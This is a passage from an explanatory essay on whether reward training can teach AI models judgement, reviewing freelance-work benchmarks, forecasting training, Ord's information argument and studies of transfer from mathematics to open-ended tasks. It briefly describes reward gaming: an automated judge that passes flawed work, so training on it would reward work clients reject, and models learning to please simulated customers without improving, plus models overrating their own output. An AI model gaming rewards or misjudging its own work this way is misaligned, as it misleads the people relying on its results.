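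Neither category covers the choice of what to research. OpenAI announced in its first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

### Freelance projects and code that maintainers would accept

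The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests models on freelance jobs, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and 3D design. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

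When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% (38 projects) within eight months. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Chance could move a score of 41.3% on 240 projects by about six points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise.

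The evaluators often objected to flaws that a casual viewer would miss. Fable 5's engagement ring design looked much better than earlier models' designs, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to replace the human evaluators. The agent opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The researchers tuned its threshold so that it matched the human evaluators on four older models, then tried it on two new ones.

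| Models | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly but passed two to three times as much of the newer models' work as it should have. It struggled to operate the professional software, so it could miss faults like the malformed bathroom. A company that used such a judge as a reward function would reward its models for work that clients would refuse.

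Models also fall short in programming, where reward training has had some of its greatest success. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a model's changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Maintainers care whether the code works, but also whether it is readable, fits the project's design and will be easy to change later. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison.

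### Explanations that have nothing to do with rewards

Models may do worse partly because they lack context. Epoch's staff remember earlier projects and know who will read a chart, while a model has to work this out from the files it can find. Hong found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre but did not reach the standard for employees, as one would expect if inside knowledge explained part of the gap. Missing context may also have affected the models' results on METR's evaluation designs, and comparing them with an experienced outsider given the same brief would help to test this. It explains less of the RLI results, because the freelancers were outsiders too and the model gets the client's brief and files, although a freelancer can usually also ask the client questions.

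Poor tools are now a weaker explanation for models' low scores than they once were. For its latest RLI tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where the work needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Fable 5 scored 15.8% with this help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, so a lack of resources is unlikely to be the main obstacle there. But models are still clumsy at operating software through a screen, so a failure to transcribe a piece of music or play-test a video game may not reflect poor judgement.

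Task length matters less than METR's curves might suggest. On the RLI, models did about as well on projects that took professionals a long time as on shorter ones, and perhaps slightly better. At OpenAI, doubling the length of a task reduced the success rate from 46% to 35%. That is a real drop, but it can't explain why agents needed help with more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, when similar models could finish week-long tasks in METR's tests.

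Graders may also be strict, and several of these scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a person would get. Suppose a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, did every project in the RLI. If the evaluators never declared a tie, the second freelancer would score 50%. If they declared a tie on 40% of projects, the score would be 70%, because ties count as successes. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is therefore closer to the level of a typical professional than it looks. The 49.1% on FrontierCode needs the same kind of comparison, because maintainers also turn down many changes written by people. Some failures, such as mistaking a badly configured experiment for a discovery, would be errors by any standard.

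In many of these failures, the models judged their own work poorly. GPT-6 Astra didn't detect its own mistake, the models in Epoch's test preferred their output to better work by people, and the Center for AI Safety added its second agent because the first tended to overrate its own work. More context or better software would help with some of these failures, but a model that can't tell good work from bad will also make poor use of extra time and tools.

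### Whether the gap is closing

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Newsroom America reports that he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the answers, and that forecasters who extrapolate from them badly overestimate what models can do in real work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' benchmark results and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available from any company on 1 September, Naam's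 estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

The size of the ratio depends heavily on the choice of 80%. A curve of METR's type, fitted to OpenAI's two October success rates, gives an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, close to Naam's figure, but a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's working week, if it is the usual 50% horizon, is less than twenty times that. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection Naam has had to answer. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The two kinds of horizon may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates presumably assume someone who knows the company's code and would work faster. These points reduce the gap Naam found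 but don't remove it.

Others have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054, but OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one in September 2026.

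Most of the forecasts that Todd scored concern mathematics, programming, usage and revenue, so they can't show that judgement is improving at the same rate. Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now were right. Todd's results are still a good reason not to treat a low score as a permanent limit, and they fit the trend on the RLI, which people grade. The odds of success there (successes per failure) rose from 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.19 about eight months later and 0.70 in November 2026, an increase of nearly 30% a month in both periods. Better tools account for some of that increase.

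Epoch's results are more mixed. Anthropic's best model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, but OpenAI's scored 65% both times. One month is too short to establish a trend, and a change of tasks could also move the scores. The RLI, OpenAI's internal figures and METR's ratings all show improvement over longer periods, so the gap is probably narrowing on many kinds of work. Nobody has measured how quickly it is narrowing on the choice of research directions, or on other work that takes years to prove right or wrong.

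The gap in the scores above could exist because reward training cannot teach this kind of judgement, or because companies have not yet applied enough reward training to this kind of work. Improvements are just as hard to explain, because each new model differs from the last in its size, data, tools and rewards all at once. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and have the same experts grade the results without knowing which copy produced them.

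## Which tasks allow enough practice

Models may fall short on judgement tasks because they have had little chance to practise them. Karpathy's three conditions for practice help show which tasks have this problem: automatic scoring, a situation the trainer can reset, and attempts that take few enough resources to repeat many times. Premise 1 of the argument for a limit is, in effect, that no program can score judgement tasks. Premise 2 is that real outcomes can't make up for this, because nobody can reset the situation or make enough attempts.

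### Checking a result and repeating an attempt

Wei's verifier's law lists five properties of scoring that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties. One such problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

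Wei points out as evidence that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check and that models have solved most of them. Progress in mathematics since then fits the prediction. We can learn much less from this evidence about tasks that are hard to check because, as Wei notes, a benchmark built on such a task would have been unlikely to become popular.

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that a task can be easy to check and still impossible to repeat thousands of times. Patel calls tasks that can be repeated this way "grindable". Programming is grindable because a trainer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and see whose code works. Online shopping is just as easy to check, since either the right item is on its way or it isn't. But a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon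 would detect the bots and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models had improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at programming. Other possible reasons include a shortage of good visual training data and the roughly one million tokens needed for an hour of video. Patel doesn't separate these causes, so the example illustrates the point but doesn't prove it.

A company can get round Amazon's objections by building a copy of the shop, but a court or an electorate is harder to copy.

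| Task | What could score it | Can a trainer reset it? | Time for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Test cases | Yes | Minutes to hours |
| Buying something online | The order record | Only on a copy of the site | Minutes |
| Arguing a court case | The verdict | No | Months or years |
| Running an election campaign | The vote count | No | Months |
| Building a company | Profits, eventually | No | Years |
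| Writing an essay | A reader's opinion | Yes | Minutes |

A model can attempt the essay as often as it likes, but no program can reliably mark it, so premise 1 applies. Premise 1 doesn't apply to the court case or the election, because a program could easily record their results. Premise 2 is the obstacle for those tasks, because a model can't get enough practice at them.

Luck makes that obstacle larger. A good lawyer with a weak case usually loses, so the verdict is a poor measure of how well the lawyer argued. Suppose better advice raises a political candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 1,600 elections with the better advice and another 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

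Some tasks meet all three conditions and still get no practice, because they are too small to justify the cost of training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that it wouldn't pay to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, when people do a hundred such things a day. This limit will shrink as training gets cheaper, and it doesn't show that rewards can't teach the skill.

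### How much one result can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reward training gives a model very little information for the computation it uses. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, a pass-or-fail mark provides on average

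information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides, on average, 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. On very hard tasks almost every attempt fails, so one more failure provides little information. Longer attempts don't raise the limit, and a month of work with a single pass or fail at the end still provides at most one bit on average.

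Pre-training on text provides much more information than training on rewards. The model predicts every token, and the training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token. Ord estimates that this provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the training. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore provides about 30,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length at a mathematics problem provides at most one bit. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord estimates that pre-training provides roughly a million times as much information per unit of computation.

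Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Many of the bits in web text are worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while a small number of useful bits can improve a model a lot. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were right. Pre-training provides that many in under two million tokens, a tiny part of the text a language model is trained on. Yet R1-Zero improved enormously at competition mathematics. A few bits seem to be enough to select among things a model can already do, though they could hardly teach it a body of knowledge it lacks.

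A more detailed score would raise the limit on how much a model can learn from each result. An investment's return, for example, contains more information than a simple record of whether it made money. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from such a number. A company founder also gets very few results, whether the scores are detailed or simple.

### Delay and change

Suppose it takes two years to find out whether an investment was a good one. A model that learns from each result before making its next decision will get through five rounds in a decade. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 rounds, which at two years each would take 20,800 years. A large fund could make a thousand small investments in every round. That would give the model many more results to learn from, but it could still correct its approach only five times in a decade. The AI company would also have replaced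 the model several times before the first results came in.

By then the results may also be out of date. For example, a model trained on the outcomes of start-ups founded when interest rates were near zero might learn that fast growth matters more than profit, and keep recommending fast growth after rates had risen. More data from the same period would only increase its confidence. Patel notes that learning in a changing environment that nobody can reset is a known open problem in reinforcement learning.

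A more capable model will not necessarily notice when the lessons of the past no longer apply. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models on quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly change course, a pattern common in finance and epidemics. The more capable models made worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. Part of the test used a simulated world, so the models couldn't have read the answers beforehand. The finding isn't specific to reward training.

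### Intuition from wins and losses in Go

Go programs show that a system can learn a lot from feedback that comes late and records only a win or a loss, if it gets enough of it. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself and learns only who won, often after 200 moves or more. A network learns to estimate the chance of winning from each position. Over millions of games, it learns to distinguish positions that tend to lead to wins from those that just happened to occur in a won game, so its estimates come to reflect which shapes on the board are strong.

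Self-play also matches the learner with an opponent it beats about half the time, which is when each result carries the most information. The opponent is a copy of the same program and improves along with the learner, so the games never become too easy.

Two copies of a language model could likewise argue thousands of mock trials overnight. But a mock trial, unlike a game of Go, needs a jury, and arguments that would fail in a real court may sway a simulated one. The rules of Go also stay the same, so no rule change can invalidate what the program learned from its early games.

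### Training on events that have already happened

A language model can practise forecasting on events that happened after its training data ended. The model has no information about these events, but the trainer already knows the outcomes and can score forecasts without waiting. A forecast doesn't change the event, so the trainer can score any number of attempts against the same outcome. Forecasting past events therefore meets all three of Karpathy's conditions.

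Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters in this way. Their reward was the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

reward = −(p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average loss is lowest when the model forecasts the real chance. If that chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% loses 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for 100%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement from this early work at 5–10%, and warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

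Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply too few questions for large-scale training. Many of their questions also have yes-or-no answers, so bad reasoning often earns a reward by chance. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, from about 248,000 news articles. A second model filtered the questions, leaving about 52,000. Over 40% of the questions chosen during filtering initially contained their own answers, and training a model without removing these leaks made it worse at forecasting.

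The form of the reward also affected the results. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became badly overconfident. With only a version of the Brier score as the reward, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence received almost no reward. Adding the two rewards together reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on 302 questions from later months than a model about fifteen times its size.

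In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training a larger model on about 10,000 past questions raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 18.8% to every question scores 22.3. Brier rewards hardly ever tie, so groups of only eight attempts were enough to avoid equal scores, which teach the model nothing. However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have picked up facts about the test period during training. In that case, some of the gain isn't forecasting skill.

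*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap by training a model on events up to February 2026 and testing it on events from the next three months. The model searched for news itself and made forecasts at several dates before each event, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 practice tasks. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it trained with only one date per event. Lower scores are better, and giving every option the same chance scores 0.771.

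To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave several other models the articles it had found before and after training, and had them forecast without searching. The articles found after training improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from weighing evidence better. That is a form of judgement, and the model learned it from about a thousand real outcomes. It still gave less probability to what happened than the crowd forecast did.

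Training improves forecasts with more than one scoring formula. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several, and every trained version had a lower (better) Brier score than the untrained model on 965 new questions.

### Forecasting against human experts

AI systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in summer 2026.

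The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the question, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus result is more convincing because it used current human forecasts.

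These successes are evidence that AI can achieve expert judgement, but training on outcomes contributed little to them. The leading systems mostly combine general models with elaborate research procedures. Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 before the company had trained any model specifically for forecasting.

Trading was one of Patel's examples of work that a model can't practise, but some founders now say their systems do it well. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but allows that the stock market result could be luck. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about it. Xu et al.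 (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that the model Chandak and colleagues trained has not been tested with real money or in tournaments against experts.

### Why decisions are harder than forecasts

To choose between options, a manager has to forecast what would happen under each, but past records show only the outcome of the option that was chosen. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it refused would have. Past outcomes can therefore be used to score forecasts about accepted borrowers, but not a decision to lend to someone the bank refused.

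Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary forecasts. Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a decision-maker. For example, a bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so hard times would follow the victory even though it didn't cause them. The institute studies cause and effect in the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows.

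Premise 2 is therefore too strong for judgements about facts that don't depend on what the expert does, as in much of diagnosis. A doctor's opinion doesn't change which disease a patient has, and hospital records contain many cases in which the correct diagnosis later became clear. The premise is more plausible for choosing a treatment, a business strategy or a line of research. A model could practise predicting the results of past experiments, but not of experiments nobody ran, because those have no recorded results.

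### Simulated workplaces

When real events can't be replayed, companies can build repeatable environments for practice. In late 2025, Patel described a supply chain of firms making environments in which AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Copies of programs such as Slack and Gmail let a thousand agents practise the same office task at once. Building these copies takes people a long time, but it is also good programming practice for AI models.

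A learner can even build its own simulator. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games. Given two hours with a new game, it would probably beat a human novice who had the same two hours, because it played out dozens of steps in its own model of the game for every step in the real one. Patel considers doing the same for the real world much more speculative.

How well this works depends on what the simulator has to imitate. A copy of Gmail only needs to respond to clicks as Gmail does, and a tester can compare it with the original. A simulated business also needs customers, colleagues and rivals, probably played by language models. A model that practises on them will learn what persuades simulated customers. If real customers are harder to persuade, its score will rise without its work improving, as in the boat race.

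A company would need real outcomes to check whether its simulated customers were realistic, though far fewer than it would need for training. A few hundred recorded sales calls might be enough for a simulated buyer. A simulated electorate would be much harder to check, because there are few comparable elections and voters' concerns change between them.

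## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to judgement

A model that can't practise a judgement task may still get better at it by practising other tasks. AI companies hope for this when they train models on as many kinds of checkable task as they can make or buy. Premise 3 of the argument for a limit is that skill from checkable tasks carries over only in part.

OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, was an early product of this approach. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, OpenAI trained it on tasks that required a web browser and Python, and presented the resulting abilities as a bridge to the harder problems people face at work. The article infers that the training made the model more reliable at the separate steps of a long job. Prompting and a longer running time then combine the steps, and judging whether the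 report is good takes human taste.

Patel finds it odd that people expect models to soon learn as humans do, yet pay to teach them Excel in advance. The two are consistent if practice on many tasks turns a model into a good learner, but that is the claim in dispute.

### Three things that could carry over

Suppose a model trained on mathematics and code has to advise a laboratory on which of five projects to fund. It might bring good work habits, such as planning, checking its figures and going back when it finds a mistake. It might also be able to learn within the session, by working out from the laboratory's old reports which kinds of project succeeded there. It might also have a sense of what is worth doing, and see that one project would succeed but answer a question nobody needs answered.

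Checkable tasks give constant practice in the habits, and an unfamiliar software project also gives practice at learning within a session. Checkable tasks give much less practice at deciding what is worth doing, because the goal comes with the task. A model could therefore gain a lot from this training and still give the laboratory poor advice.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

What carries over also depends on what the training adds in the first place. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR gives a model abilities it lacked or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Their measure was *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

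pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but given 256 attempts at each problem it is almost certain to solve all ten. After training, it always solves seven of them but never solves the other three. Its pass@1 has risen to 70%, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 70%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better than their base models (the same models before reward training) on the first attempt. The base models caught up when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook the trained ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from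 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' successes. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. Unlike a reward-trained model, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions stayed well ahead of its base model as the number of attempts grew.

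For practical work, the loss at high k matters less than it may seem, because a base model's rare successes are useful only if something can pick them out. A test suite can find the one working program among 256, but no manager will read 256 strategy memos to find the good one, so on judgement tasks users mostly want reliability. The finding does make the companies' bet depend on what the base model can already do. If reward training mainly makes a model do more often what it already does sometimes, practice at mathematics can improve its advice only to the level it already sometimes reaches.

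Longer or better-designed training may loosen that condition. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged reinforcement learning helped a model solve more puzzles made of letter shapes, a task on which its base model had done badly. They add that such evidence often comes from training on large, mixed sets of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

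Sun and colleagues ran their own experiment with Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned it into a programming task with a new syntax, so no model could have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, before returning to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

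The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles could replace the partial credit and prepare the model for the target family, which also involved patterns, but practice on equally hard puzzles that treated the colours as numbers could not.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned skills separately, such as handling gravity or a moving box, then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them in ways it had not practised. It solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

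Researchers have not settled this dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports Sun and colleagues. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a middle position: training improves a model's choices on tasks where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. But the methods that worked in the Manufactoria experiment needed either partial credit or practice on closely related puzzles, and trainers can rarely provide either for a task like choosing a line of research.

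### Training on mathematics and testing on other work

Experiments that train models on one subject and test them on another have produced results that seem to conflict. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 reward-trained models with their starting versions. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, and this gap widened during training before levelling off.

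The difference between mathematics and law can't fully explain the decline, because the copy trained on non-mathematical subjects also got worse at those subjects. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different small model, its scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, got a better result with a larger model, of 14 billion parameters. They trained it with rewards on mathematics alone and tested it on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Its average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2. A copy that learned to imitate an even larger model's solutions to the same problems fell to 21.1, so how a model trains on mathematics can matter more than the subject. On mathematics problems, reward training mainly changed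 the model's use of connecting words such as "but" and "so", which suggests it was learning habits of reasoning. However, one conversation test, on which the model had scored only 10% before training, accounts for 60% of the gain, and the score for following instructions barely moved.

Both studies used questions with known answers, whereas writing and advice are closer to judgement. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) conclude in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that reasoning learned from checkable tasks does not generalise well to open-ended ones such as essay outlines and meal plans, but their results are mixed. On a creative writing test scored out of 100, one base model scored 39.1 and a version trained with rewards for mathematics scored 53.2. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same base model on ordinary requests, with a reward model scoring the answers, and their version scored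 only slightly higher, at 54.0. The gap was much wider on a test of real users' requests, scored from −100 to 100, where the base model scored −65.8, the mathematics version 4.9 and the ordinary-requests version 22.2. The comparison is rough because different teams trained the two versions on different data. Some of the worst performers in the study had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the method that did so much damage in Huan's experiment.

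Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model with the same procedure and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. The AlpacaEval score is the share of answers that a judge model picks over a reference model's, adjusted for length.

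| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Check against the known answer | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Many subjects | Check against the known answer | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with checked answers produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that training on conversation with a reward model did. On a second test of open-ended answers, the share was 71%. Transfer from mathematics to conversation was therefore large but incomplete. Transfer was stronger in the other direction, with training on conversation improving mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The pattern held for a model twice the size and for a second judge. When Yin and colleagues went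 on to train the conversation model on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

An AlpacaEval score differs greatly from an expert's verdict. The winning copy also had an advantage, because its reward model and the judge both favour answers that people tend to like. Transfer to good investment decisions may well be incomplete if transfer to pleasing answers is, but no experiment here tested that. All of Yin's tests involved single answers without extended reasoning, so they can't show whether a model has got better at learning over a long session.

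### The disagreement between Anthropic and Ord

The strongest published case for optimism is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. The company's staff use its Claude models for much of their work. The paper reports that every ability Anthropic can measure has improved along the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to a computer cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. This is a good example of learning within a session, though the fix was easy to check.

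Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

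Anthropic acknowledges that the scores don't show Claude has better judgement than its researchers, because it chose moments when the researcher had done badly. The trend in the scores is more useful, although with 129 cases chance could move each score by eight or nine points. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, a tendency Epoch AI found when models compared their work with people's. A rising score is evidence of transfer only if the model wasn't trained directly on similar work, and outsiders can't tell whether it was because AI companies rarely publish their training tasks.

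Anthropic grants that Claude still falls well short at choosing goals, and that it is unclear whether current training methods can close the gap. But it argues that "research taste" may be one more skill that models lack at first and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Jokes are a weaker precedent than they seem, because models may have learned to explain them from the many people who do so online. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so models that do this quickly would speed up research even if people kept choosing its direction.

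Toby Ord took a different view in June 2026. He expected AI ability to level off lower on work that can't be checked than on work that can. Anthropic's measurements don't rule this out, because a skill that will level off lower still improves at first, and may keep pace with other skills until it nears its limit.

Lambert's view is closer to Ord's. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (October 2026) predicted that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on many processors at once. Much of this work can be measured by a number, such as training speed or the cost of an answer. Lambert thinks researchers who expect AI to surpass them soon are reacting to this faster engineering, which will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". But Lambert also observes that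 companies see a return on the training environments they buy, even though many researchers consider those environments poor. This supports the other side, because better environments might produce more transfer than anyone has seen so far.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the more basic objection that models generalise worse than people. If so, a model needs much more varied practice than a person to reach the same general skill. The companies are in effect trying to supply that variety, and their approach may work for office software long before it works for choosing research projects.

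The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan advises people to develop taste and judgement as skills that complement AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the tasks that partly involve working out what to do next, because "unknown unknowns" will make them unwilling to hand those over. This is a prediction about what people will delegate, and it could come true even if skill from checkable tasks carried over well to judgement.

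### A slower climb or a lower plateau

If skill carries over only partly, practice on checkable tasks might lead to the same level of judgement more slowly, or it might stop helping at a lower level. On the first possibility, a contributor to a forum discussion, *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks*, guesses that a model needs three to ten times as much training when it practises on a related checkable task, such as olympiad problems when the aim is to compare the clarity of two proofs, and a rich company could pay for that.

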